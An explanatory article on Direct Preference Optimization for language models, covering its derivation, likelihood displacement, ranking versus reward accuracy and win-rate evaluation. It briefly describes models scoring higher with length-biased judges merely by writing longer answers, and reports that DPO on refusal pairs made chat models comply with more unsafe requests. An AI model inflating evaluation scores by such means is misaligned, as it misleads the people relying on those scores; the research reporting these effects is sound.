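# Why preference training on whole responses differs from what language models generate

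## How DPO scores a response and how a model writes one

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. Developers adjust the model using comparisons in which a person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response form a preference pair. Until 2023, the standard way to use these pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model on the pairs to give high scores to the kind of answer people like. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

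*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced all this with a single step. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs by comparing the probabilities it gives to the two answers. It needs no separate reward model and no generation during training, which reduces the computation required. The first experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. A family of variants followed, known as direct alignment algorithms. DPO is now often one of several training stages. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes recent systems as pipelines that mix preference training on fixed data with reinforcement learning on the model's own output.

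DPO computes its score from two finished responses, so nothing in a training run depends on what the model itself writes. When the model is in use, it writes a third response.

### From token probabilities to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response, its sequence likelihood, is the product of these token probabilities. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a likelihood of 0.36. Since such products shrink fast, software adds logarithms instead: −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02, which is the log of 0.36. (Some variants of DPO then divide by the number of tokens.)

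If a response has 200 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.8, the likelihood of the whole response is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. The model will almost certainly never generate that exact response, even though each token is likely given the ones before it.

A model scores a finished response in one pass by computing the probability of each token in it. To write a response, it also needs a decoding rule for choosing tokens. Random sampling draws each token with the probability the model gives it, so over many attempts a response appears with a frequency equal to its likelihood. A temperature T sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to one. Candidate tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at temperature 2. As the temperature falls to zero,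 the probability of the most likely token approaches one, and this limit is called greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, which may not produce the most likely response. Suppose a model opens with "Yes" 60% of the time and then splits evenly between two continuations, and opens with "No" 40% of the time and always continues the same way. Greedy decoding starts with "Yes" and produces a response with a probability of 30%, although the "No" response has a probability of 40%.

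### The derivation of DPO

DPO starts from the same objective as RLHF. The model in training, which the literature calls the policy, should earn high reward without drifting far from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model that training starts from. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to a response y, ref(y) for the reference model's probability, and r(y) for the reward. All three also depend on the prompt, which the notation here leaves out. The aim is to maximize

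average reward − β · KL(π, ref)

where the average runs over responses that the policy generates. The KL divergence measures drift: it is the average of log(π(y)/ref(y)), again over the policy's own responses. The constant β sets the price of drifting.

This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution

best(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over every possible response, so that the probabilities add up to one. A little algebra turns the objective into β log Z − β · KL(π, best). The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the optimum is π = best. In words: take the reference model, multiply each response's probability by the exponential of its reward over β, and rescale. Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because the sum runs over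 all possible texts, and so RLHF has to approach this optimum by generating and scoring.

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round and solved it for the reward:

r(y) = β log(best(y)/ref(y)) + β log Z

On this reading, any policy is optimal for some reward function, which can be worked out from the policy's probabilities. The first term, computed for the policy in training, is that policy's implicit reward. If the policy makes a response three times as likely as the reference model did, the response's implicit reward is β ln 3, up to a constant.

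The remaining link is between rewards and comparisons, and DPO takes it from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. Under this model the probability that a labeller prefers A to B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal rewards give 50%. A lead of 1.79 gives six chances in seven. Only the difference between the rewards counts, so the term β log Z, which is the same for every response to a prompt, cancels, and with it goes the one quantity that nobody could compute. What is left is the DPO loss for a pair with preferred response w and rejected response l:

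margin = β log(π(w)/ref(w)) − β log(π(l)/ref(l))

loss = −log σ(margin)

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so the margin is zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. Each update pushes log π(w) up and log π(l) down, both weighted by σ(−margin). This weight falls from one half at the start to one seventh when the margin reaches 1.79, so pairs that the policy already separates well count for less. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

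The margin has a second form, which Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, obtain by regrouping the four terms:

margin = β log(π(w)/π(l)) − β log(ref(w)/ref(l))

The second part stays constant throughout training, so the policy enters the loss only through the ratio π(w)/π(l). Doubling both likelihoods, or dividing both by a thousand, leaves the loss unchanged. As Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, a positive margin means only that the policy has raised the likelihood of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. The preferred response may still be less likely than the rejected one, and both may have lost probability.

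### Two policies with the same loss

In a simple example, the reference model gives three possible responses, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Every pair in the data has A as the preferred response and B as the rejected one, so C never appears. We set β = 1 and compare two policies that training might produce.

| | Reference model | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|
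| Probability of A (preferred) | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Probability of B (rejected) | 0.30 | 0.085 | 0.03 |
| Probability of C (not in the data) | 0.20 | 0.065 | 0.67 |
| Margin between A and B | 0 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| KL divergence from the reference model | 0 | 0.27 | 0.59 |

Both policies make A ten times as likely as B, while the reference model's ratio of A to B is five to three. Ten divided by five thirds is six, so the margin is ln 6 and the loss is 0.154 for both policies. Yet under random sampling, the first policy writes A 85% of the time and the second writes it 30% of the time. If each response were a single token, greedy decoding would make the first policy always write A and the second always write C.

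In the second policy, the preferred response became less likely even though the loss improved, an effect called likelihood displacement. Whether that is bad depends on C. If C is a better answer than A, the second policy is the better one, and the data did not include the best response. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, construct such a case, where the model generalizes from its training pairs and correctly moves probability from both responses to an optimal one outside the data. They also show that without such generalization, DPO can mistakenly raise the probability of a poor response and reach the same loss.

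Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first policy's implicit rewards predict that people would prefer A to C 84% of the time, while the second policy's predict that they would prefer C to A 85% of the time. No pair in the data tests either prediction. A single comparison in which A beat C would distinguish the two policies, giving a loss of 0.17 for the first and 1.88 for the second.

In this example, C has a fifth of the reference model's probability. In real training data, with responses of 200 tokens, A and B together have almost none of it, and C, which stands for everything else the model could write, has nearly all.

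Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) give a more extreme example in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. Their reference model gives the third response zero probability, yet a policy that assigns 0.1 to the preferred response, 0 to the rejected one and 0.9 to the third still minimizes the DPO loss. They then trained small networks on eight prompts and eight responses, using preference pairs that covered only some of the prompt-response combinations. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the pairs from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO, with its explicit KL penalty, kept the probability of such responses low.

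### What the equivalence with RLHF assumes

All of this is consistent with the derivation. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) states the standard result that DPO and reward-based training have the same optimum on the population loss, which is the loss with unlimited data. Chen and colleagues give that optimum for a single pair. The ratio of A's probability to B's under the policy should equal the same ratio under the reference model multiplied by the labellers' odds for A raised to the power 1/β. With a reference ratio of 5/3, β = 1 and six labellers in seven preferring A, the policy's ratio should be 5/3 × 6 = 10, and both policies in the table have exactly this ratio.

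Comparisons with C would decide between the two policies. Suppose the data also cover C, and labellers rate it equal to B. Then only one distribution fits every ratio: 0.857 for A, 0.086 for B and 0.057 for C, which is close to the first policy. The second policy is no longer a solution when the data cover every response and the loss is fully minimized, so theory that assumes both conditions does not predict it.

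DPO's performance guarantee depends on a demanding coverage condition. Song and colleagues prove that DPO's shortfall from the optimum is at most proportional to a constant times the square root of its error on the training distribution. That constant has to bound π(y)/ref(y) for every policy and every response. Since a policy may put all its weight on one response, the constant is at least one over the smallest probability the reference model gives any response, so it is enormous for long texts. If some responses have no coverage, the guarantee no longer holds. A policy can then match the true rewards almost perfectly on the covered responses and still drift infinitely far from the reference model. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise notes that DPO allows an arbitrary solution on outputs that the data do not cover.

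RLHF needs less, because it measures the KL divergence on responses the policy has just generated. In the table, the second policy has drifted more than twice as far as the first, so a penalty on generated text would be larger for the second. DPO includes the penalty only through its derivation, so the penalty acts only on the responses in the data. Song and colleagues tested keeping the DPO loss on fixed pairs and adding a KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled samples. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49, and the share of summaries that GPT-4 judged better than the comparison summary rose from 44% to 50%.

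RLHF can have the same problem, because a reward model fitted only to pairs of A and B has no information about C either. If it happened to rate C 1.72 above A, the RLHF optimum would be the second policy. Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can reach from a reward model fitted to the data also minimizes the DPO loss, but the reverse is not true. Unlike in DPO, C turns up during RLHF training, where the penalty applies and developers can notice it.

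Optimization is the next weak point. Most datasets record one verdict per pair, so if A wins, the loss keeps falling however large A's margin over B becomes. Driving the loss to zero would reduce B's probability to zero and leave A and C to share the rest in any proportion. Real runs stop before that. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) notes that DPO's KL constraint holds only at the optimum, not during training, so a run that stops early has no guarantee about where the remaining probability went.

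DPO's derivation also assumes that the model can represent any distribution over responses. This assumption can fail even with unlimited data, because real networks have far fewer parameters than there are possible texts. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a toy case with three responses whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, and increasing it makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. If most of the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO increases the parameter to fit them, which makes the second response, the best one, less likely. The average reward falls below its level before training, even though the reference model gave all three responses equal probability and the labels followed Bradley-Terry exactly.

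The other assumption is the Bradley-Terry model itself. If people prefer A to B by three to one and B to C by three to one, the model implies that they prefer A to C by nine to one. Real preferences may not multiply this way, or may be circular. Wills and colleagues measure the mismatch by adding up the log-odds around each triangle of responses, which gives zero when the model holds. They show that a larger network cannot remove the resulting error.

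Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the equivalence fails whenever the reference model ranks a pair of responses badly enough. But Chen and colleagues' formula gives both methods the same optimum even then, so the objection seems to apply more to that optimum than to the equivalence.

### Training on given text and continuing one's own

The three-response example treats each response as a single choice, but a real model makes hundreds of choices in a row. This creates a second difference between how DPO scores a response and how a model writes one. When DPO computes the likelihood of a response, it uses the probability of each token given the earlier tokens in that response. The twentieth token is therefore scored given nineteen tokens that somebody else may have chosen, whereas a model generating its own response has to continue from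 nineteen tokens it chose itself.

This mismatch is usually called exposure bias. Suppose a model has a 1% chance at each token of producing text unlike anything in its training data. If the steps are independent, about 87% of its responses will have done so at least once within 200 tokens, and from then on the model is continuing a kind of text it never trained on. The problem predates preference training, and earlier work on sequence models tried remedies such as scheduled sampling, which mixes the model's own tokens into the training text. Zhao and colleagues suggest distinguishing how often the model reaches a useful opening, or prefix, from how likely it is to choose a good next token once there. Training on given text can greatly improve the second without making the model any more likely to produce the prefix.

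Whether a method suffers from this depends on where its responses come from. Offline training uses a fixed set of responses, while online training keeps adding responses that the current model has just generated. On-policy data are responses from the model in training or one very close to it, while off-policy data come from elsewhere, such as people, other models or a much earlier version. Zhao and colleagues stress that these two distinctions are related but not identical. For example, the original DPO recipe samples both responses from the reference model, has people label them, and then trains on the fixed result. This training is offline, but its data are on-policy at the first update and become less so as the model in training moves away from the reference model.

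Many developers reuse public datasets, which often contain responses from other models. Rafailov and colleagues foresaw this and advised first training the reference model on the preferred responses, to bring it closer to the data. This reduces the initial mismatch but doesn't address the model's later drift during DPO training. Calandriello and colleagues warn that offline training can produce a policy that has a low loss but makes bad choices outside the data.

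### Judging what the model writes

To find out what a trained model writes, researchers have to generate responses from it. The model answers a set of prompts, and a judge compares each answer with another answer to the same prompt. The judge may be a person but is usually another language model. The common measure is the win rate, which is the share of comparisons that the model wins.

In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare model summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. At temperature zero, DPO's win rate was about 61% and PPO's was about 57%. The results also depended on the decoding temperature. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to the level of the model before any fine-tuning, while DPO's held up much better.

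The results also depend on the judge. In a head-to-head test against PPO, people preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time, while GPT-4 with a simple prompt chose them only 47% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. When they added a question to the prompt about which summary was more concise, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time.

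If a judge prefers longer answers, a language model can look better merely because it writes more. The length-controlled win rate corrects for this by fitting a statistical model to the judge's verdicts, with the difference in length as one input, and estimating how often the language model would win if both answers were equally long. AlpacaEval 2.0, a widely used chat benchmark, reports both the raw and length-controlled win rates. When Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO, its raw win rate on this benchmark rose from 25.3% to 30.9%, while its length-controlled win rate rose less than half as much, from 26.0% to 28.4%.

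## Models that still rank the rejected answer as more likely

A preference-trained model can still give the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. A low DPO loss doesn't rule this out, because the loss only measures change from the reference model. In 2024 Chen and colleagues tested openly released models of up to 7 billion parameters. On most datasets, the preference-trained models ranked the preferred response higher in fewer than 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. They also worked out how the loss can keep falling while the ranking stays wrong, and compared ranking accuracy with the quality of what the model writes.

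### Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy π gives the preferred response w at least as high a likelihood as the rejected response l. Reward accuracy is the share in which w has the higher implicit reward, meaning that π(w)/ref(w) is greater than π(l)/ref(l), where ref is the reference model.

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.10, and training changes these to 0.02 and 0.08. The pair counts as correct for reward accuracy because the preferred response's probability has doubled while the rejected one's has fallen. It still counts as wrong for ranking accuracy because the model remains four times as likely to generate the rejected response.

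Training software tends to report reward accuracy. For example, the sample DPO code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) logs a "pair accuracy" that compares implicit rewards. The SimPO paper, which introduced a DPO variant with no reference model, reports that ranking by implicit reward and ranking by likelihood agreed on only about half of the training pairs. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy the more practical measure because users get samples from π, not π/ref.

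Raw likelihood tends to favor shorter responses. Two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a likelihood of 0.25, while ten tokens with a probability of 0.8 each have a likelihood of only 0.11, even though the model assigns a higher probability to every token in the longer response. Preferred responses are usually longer, which lowers ranking accuracy based on raw likelihood. Chen and colleagues therefore also report a length-normalized version, which compares the geometric mean of the token probabilities. However, nobody knows how to sample from the normalized score.

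### What the released models scored

The main test used a validation set from AlpacaFarm, in which four people judged each pair of responses. Chen and colleagues used these votes to estimate how strongly people preferred one response. They then used the previous section's formula for the optimum, which combines the reference model's ratio with the labellers' odds and β, to compute an idealized ranking accuracy. This is the score of a policy that optimizes the DPO or RLHF objective perfectly. Since they didn't know every model's β, they tried five values from 0.01 to 10 and reported the median.

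| Model | Raw accuracy | Median ideal, raw | Length-normalized accuracy | Median ideal, length-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The first two models were trained with DPO and the other two with RLHF. All four fall short of the ideal by 19 to 59 percentage points.

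The raw figures probably reflect response length more than preference training. On the test pairs of HH-RLHF, a dialogue dataset from Anthropic, all 14 models that Chen and colleagues measured scored between 45.5% and 46.7%. These included untuned base models and GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019. If the shorter response nearly always has the higher likelihood, every model will score close to the share of pairs in which people preferred the shorter response.

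DPO barely changed how often Zephyr and Tulu 2 ranked the preferred answer above the rejected one on AlpacaFarm. Zephyr's length-normalized accuracy was 54.5% before DPO and 54.3% after, and Tulu 2's went from 53.2% to 53.4%.

The raw ideals also look too high. Idealized accuracy falls as β rises, so the median of the five values is the one for β = 1. At that setting, a three-to-one vote adds only 1.1 to the log of π(w)/π(l). A unanimous vote adds about 6.9, because Chen and colleagues replaced a zero share of votes with 0.001. Ten extra tokens in the preferred response, each with a probability of one half, would cancel a unanimous vote. Corrections this small seem unlikely to raise raw accuracy from about 42% to 99%. The length-normalized ideals are more believable, since average log-probabilities per token usually differ by less than one. On those ideals, the gap is still more than 40 points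 for three of the four models.

### How the loss falls while the order stays wrong

Chen and colleagues tracked how rankings changed as they trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, using three random seeds each. For the Pythia model, they followed 1,000 training pairs over five epochs, or passes through the data. The loss fell steadily and the margins grew, but when held-out loss reached its minimum, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it had ranked wrongly at the start. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after that, when the model was already overfitting.

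The explanation takes a few lines of algebra. Let c be the reference model's log-ratio in favour of the rejected response, log(ref(l)/ref(w)). A positive c means that the pair starts out in the wrong order. The margin is then

margin = β log(π(w)/π(l)) + βc

The policy ranks the pair correctly when π(w) is at least π(l), which makes the first term zero or more and the margin at least βc. In terms of the loss, the pair is in the right order if and only if

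loss ≤ −log σ(βc)

Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693, whatever its value of c. The table shows how far the loss must fall before the pair's order flips when β = 0.1, a common setting, and the weight σ(−margin) that DPO puts on the pair at that point, compared with 0.5 at the start. The last column follows from the formula for the optimum.

| c | Rejected response's initial advantage | Loss needed for the right order | Weight at the flip | Labellers' odds needed for the ideal policy to flip the pair |
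|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times as likely | 0.644 | 0.48 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 10 | 22,000 times | 0.313 | 0.27 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ times | 0.007 | 0.007 | 148 to 1 |

A c of 50 is less extreme than it sounds, because between two responses of 200 tokens it means the preferred response's token probabilities are about 22% lower on average. The loss on such a pair can fall from 0.693 to 0.05, which looks like near-perfect learning, while the model still ranks the rejected response as more likely. By then DPO gives the pair little weight. Yang and colleagues describe this as a region in which policies can become trapped, and *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls it "premature satisfaction". At c = 10 the word "trapped" seems too strong, because the pair keeps more than half of its initial weight until the preferred response becomes the more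 likely one.

The last column points to a different cause, which more training can't remove. At c = 50, if labellers favour the preferred response by less than 148 to 1, even a perfectly trained policy will still rank the rejected response as more likely. This is because the objective penalises moving away from the reference model, and here the penalty for correcting the order is larger than the gain.

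The hardest pair that Chen and colleagues list for Pythia is a conversation about VPN services, with a c of 457.6. The preferred response is a long paragraph of advice on comparing providers, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." At the best checkpoint, the loss on this pair averaged 3.05 over the three seeds, well above its starting value, so training had made the ranking worse. In general, the hard pairs were much longer than the easy ones, and the reference model had already correctly ranked most of the pairs that the trained model got right. Chen and colleagues take this as a reason to start from stronger reference models and to collect fresh pairs from the current model during training.

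### Ranking accuracy and win rate

How a model ranks the two answers in a training pair matters little to users unless the ranking is linked to what the model writes. Chen and colleagues tested this link with Pythia 2.8B. At a series of checkpoints during DPO training, the model answered 500 prompts from the training set, and GPT-4 compared its answers with the reference model's. At the same checkpoints, they measured ranking accuracy and how far the model's weights had moved from their starting values.

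In a further experiment, they changed the loss by multiplying the reference model's term in the margin by a constant γ, which is 1 in ordinary DPO. A pair is in the right order when its loss is below −log σ(βγc), so a smaller γ makes wrongly ordered pairs easier to correct. At γ = 0, the reference term disappears and the threshold is 0.693 for every pair. They trained models with nine values of γ from 0 to 2 and took the best checkpoint of each.

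In both experiments, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the weights were close to where they started. As the weights moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the fall, since the loss on test data was still improving when it began. In the experiment with γ, the two measures moved in the same direction when the reference term was strong (γ of 1.25 or more).

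Chen and colleagues speculate that pushing the margin too far damages the writing ability the model acquired in pre-training, but the experiment can't confirm this. It used one small model and one dataset, and with 500 prompts a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about two percentage points. Still, the result does show that training can improve how a model ranks the answers in its training pairs while making the answers it writes worse. The same pattern appears in comparisons of offline and online training.

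### Is ranking the right goal?

Chen and colleagues partly concede the objection that nobody uses a chat model to rank pre-written answers. They don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality, and they say a model could become excellent at classifying preference pairs without writing good text.

The objection is stronger for raw likelihoods, as the VPN example shows. Imagine a model that replies to that conversation with useful advice 999,999 times in a million and writes "You're welcome." once. The advice can be worded in many ways, so any particular 200-token version will typically have a likelihood far below one in a million. The model therefore fails the ranking test on this pair, even though it almost never writes the bad answer. The argument that ranking accuracy is closer to what users see holds for those two exact strings, but the model will hardly ever produce the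 long one. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, adds that likelihood depends on formatting, tokenization and how typical the style is, none of which makes an answer more useful.

Ranking the responses correctly is not enough either. In the earlier three-response example, both policies ranked A above B, but one of them wrote A only 30% of the time. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that if the best answer is missing from the pairs, DPO has no direct way to make it more likely. For mathematics and other tasks with right and wrong answers, *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) argues that training should target the absolute probability of the correct answer rather than its rank relative to other answers.

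The toy case of Gopalan and colleagues can also have the opposite outcome, in which the output improves even though the model ranks the responses in the wrong order. In one run, the three responses had rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and there were equal numbers of each kind of comparison. DPO changed their probabilities from one third each to 0.21, 0.48 and 0.31 respectively. The worst response became more likely than the middling one, but the average reward rose from 1 to 1.17 because the best response also became more likely.

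Some of the preference labels may also be wrong. GPT-4 labelled the widely used UltraFeedback dataset, and its reported agreement with human judges is only 59–68%. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) removed pairs whose order conflicted with a separate reward model's ranking, and DPO on the remaining pairs gave better results on almost all benchmarks for both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Some of the pairs that DPO fails to flip are presumably mislabelled and should not be flipped.

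*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea by reducing the weight of pairs that the model ranks incorrectly and concentrating on those it ranks correctly. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this method achieved a length-controlled win rate of 54.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 48.2% for DPO. Emphasizing the incorrectly ranked pairs instead produced a worse result than plain DPO. This is good evidence against trying to correct every pair, but it bears only indirectly on likelihoods, because *FocalPO* judges whether a pair is ranked correctly by its implicit rewards.

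Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, instead define the ideal policy as one whose probabilities match people's preferences. If three people in four prefer A to B, the model should write A three times as often as B. Under that definition, ranking the rejected response as more likely is always an error. They prove that DPO and a broad class of related methods can't improve the policy on prompts where the reference model is poor without also moving it away from the ideal on prompts where the reference model is already perfect. Their alternative method trains the policy's probabilities directly. On AlpacaEval 2, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained this way had a length-controlled win rate of 20.3%, against 16.7% for DPO, while the raw win rate was 14.6% for both.

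The definition makes sense for a short list of possible responses, but it is very demanding for open-ended text, because each wording of a good answer would have to be more likely than "You're welcome." The win rates are not conclusive either, since the new loss differs from DPO in other ways besides its effect on the ranking.

### Tests on newer models

Later measurements give higher scores than those of 2024, but they use different pairs. Li tested Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 5,120 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, using length-normalized likelihood. Accuracy rose with size and ranged from 61% for the smallest base model to 77% for the largest instruction-tuned one. Instruction tuning helped at every size, most clearly at 7 billion parameters, where accuracy went from 73% to 77%. The models did well on code and less well on refusals and safety.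 Instruction tuning covers several stages of training, so the four-point gain can't be credited to preference training alone.

*AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) comes closer to repeating the original comparison because it reports ranking accuracy and win rates for the same training methods. The paper's own method, also called AMaPO, strengthens the training signal for misranked pairs and weakens it for correctly ranked ones. The accuracies below are for UltraFeedback pairs similar to the training data, and the win rates are length-controlled results on AlpacaEval 2.

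| Starting model | Method | Ranking accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B base | DPO | 64.7% | 18.2% |
| | SimPO | 78.1% | 22.0% |
| | AMaPO | 77.3% | 26.4% |
| Mistral-7B instruct | DPO | 82.2% | 26.8% |
| | SimPO | 81.4% | 32.1% |
| | AMaPO | 82.9% | 34.5% |

In the Llama rows, DPO is worst on both measures, which fits the view that order matters. But AMaPO wins considerably more often than SimPO despite ranking slightly fewer pairs correctly. In the Mistral rows, the three methods are within two points of each other on ranking but almost eight points apart on win rate. When Deng and colleagues varied β in their own method, ranking accuracy and win rate rose and then fell together, rather than diverging as Chen and colleagues saw. However, Deng and colleagues treat raw and length-normalized order as equivalent, which fails whenever the two responses differ enough in length.

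Results on RM-Bench, a benchmark that separates style from content, suggest that the likelihood order depends heavily on style. The DPO-trained Llama base model ranked 92% of pairs correctly when the preferred response also had the better style, 57% when the styles were equal, and 15% when the preferred response had the worse style.

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) adds a penalty on the reference model's greedy response, which applies only while the policy still gives the rejected response a higher likelihood than the preferred one. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) trains Qwen, Gemma and Llama models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on ranked lists of responses. Every list-based method it tests recovers the intended order better than the untrained model, and most also win more than half of their comparisons with that model. The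 exception, a list version of DPO on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, improved the order but won only 48.6% of its comparisons.

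## Refusal training that reduced refusals

DPO can weaken the behaviour that its preference pairs reward. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained two chat models on pairs meant to make them refuse unsafe requests. The refusal rate of one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fell from 74.4% to 33.4% on those requests. The preferred refusals had lost probability, and answers that complied with the requests had gained it. Misranking doesn't explain the drop, because the preferred responses were generally still more likely than the rejected ones.

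This is likelihood displacement, the effect seen in the second policy of the three-response example. Razin and colleagues, who coined the term, measure it by the average log-probability of the preferred responses over all pairs. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports evidence that the lost probability shifts towards responses outside the data. Displacement is benign when the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, such as the same answer in other words, and catastrophic when they are much worse, such as the opposite answer.

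### One prompt and one token

In the simplest experiments, each run used one prompt with single-token responses. The prompts came from the Persona dataset and asked the model whether it would say a given statement. Razin and colleagues first fine-tuned each model for one pass on 1,000 prompts with suitable one-word answers. They then picked one prompt at random, chose a preferred and a rejected token, and ran 100 steps of DPO with β = 0.1. They repeated this with up to ten prompts per token pair, excluding runs in which the loss did not fall at every step.

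| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Similar tokens that gained | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | other forms of "yes" | none listed |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space | "Yes" in several forms |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | other forms of "yes" | none listed |
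| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | other forms of "no" | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other forms of "yes" | none listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | other forms of "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The probabilities show the largest fall between any two steps of a run, averaged over runs, so they don't always match the model's probabilities at the end of training.

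The largest fall in probability in the table, from 0.99 to 0.03, was benign. Llama's vocabulary has separate tokens for "Yes", "yes" and the same words after a space, and the probability moved from one of these tokens to the others, which a user would hardly have noticed. The harmful shifts happened when the preferred and rejected tokens meant nearly the same thing. For example, training OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to answer "Yes".

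Likelihoods can fall without any of the causes that earlier papers had proposed, which were models too small to fit all the pairs, the number of pairs or tokens, and the fine-tuning that comes before DPO. Here they fell when an 8-billion-parameter model had only one pair of single tokens to fit, and they also fell without the preliminary fine-tuning. The same happened with IPO, a variant of DPO that trains toward a fixed gap between the two log-probabilities instead of an ever larger one.

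### The refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues tested refusal training on Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark that measures how often models refuse such requests. Both models already refused most of the prompts. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. A refusal was always preferred to a compliant answer. When both responses were of the same kind, a reward model chose between them. They then trained each model with DPO on 85% of its own pairs.

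On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. None of the preference pairs ranked a compliant answer above a refusal, so this training, unlike much safety training, did not have to balance refusals against helpfulness.

The two models were already fairly safe, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. In these pairs, as with "No" over "Never", training has to separate two responses that serve the same purpose. Further tests support this reading. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of compliant answers. Picking the winner at random among similar responses had much the same effect.

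The models generated all of these responses themselves, so the data were on-policy at the start of training, but many refusals still disappeared. Razin and colleagues also trained on responses from SORRY-Bench that a range of other models had written and people had labelled. With these data, the preferred responses became more likely and the refusal rate did not drop, probably because the pairs contrasted refusals with compliant answers more clearly.

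This is awkward for developers who alternate between generating responses and training on them. As a model becomes safer, more of its response pairs will contain two refusals, unless the developers select pairs whose responses contrast.

### Why the opposite answer gains

The mechanism is easiest to see with single tokens. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, its hidden vector h. Each token in the vocabulary also has an output vector, which Razin and colleagues call its unembedding. A token's score is the dot product of its output vector with h, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. The log of the ratio between the probabilities of "No" and "Never" is therefore

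(W_No − W_Never) · h

where W stands for an output vector. DPO training increases this quantity. If only h can change, the gradient moves it in the direction W_No − W_Never. The score of every other token then changes by the dot product of its own output vector with the same difference. A token can gain a lot this way without resembling "No" at all.

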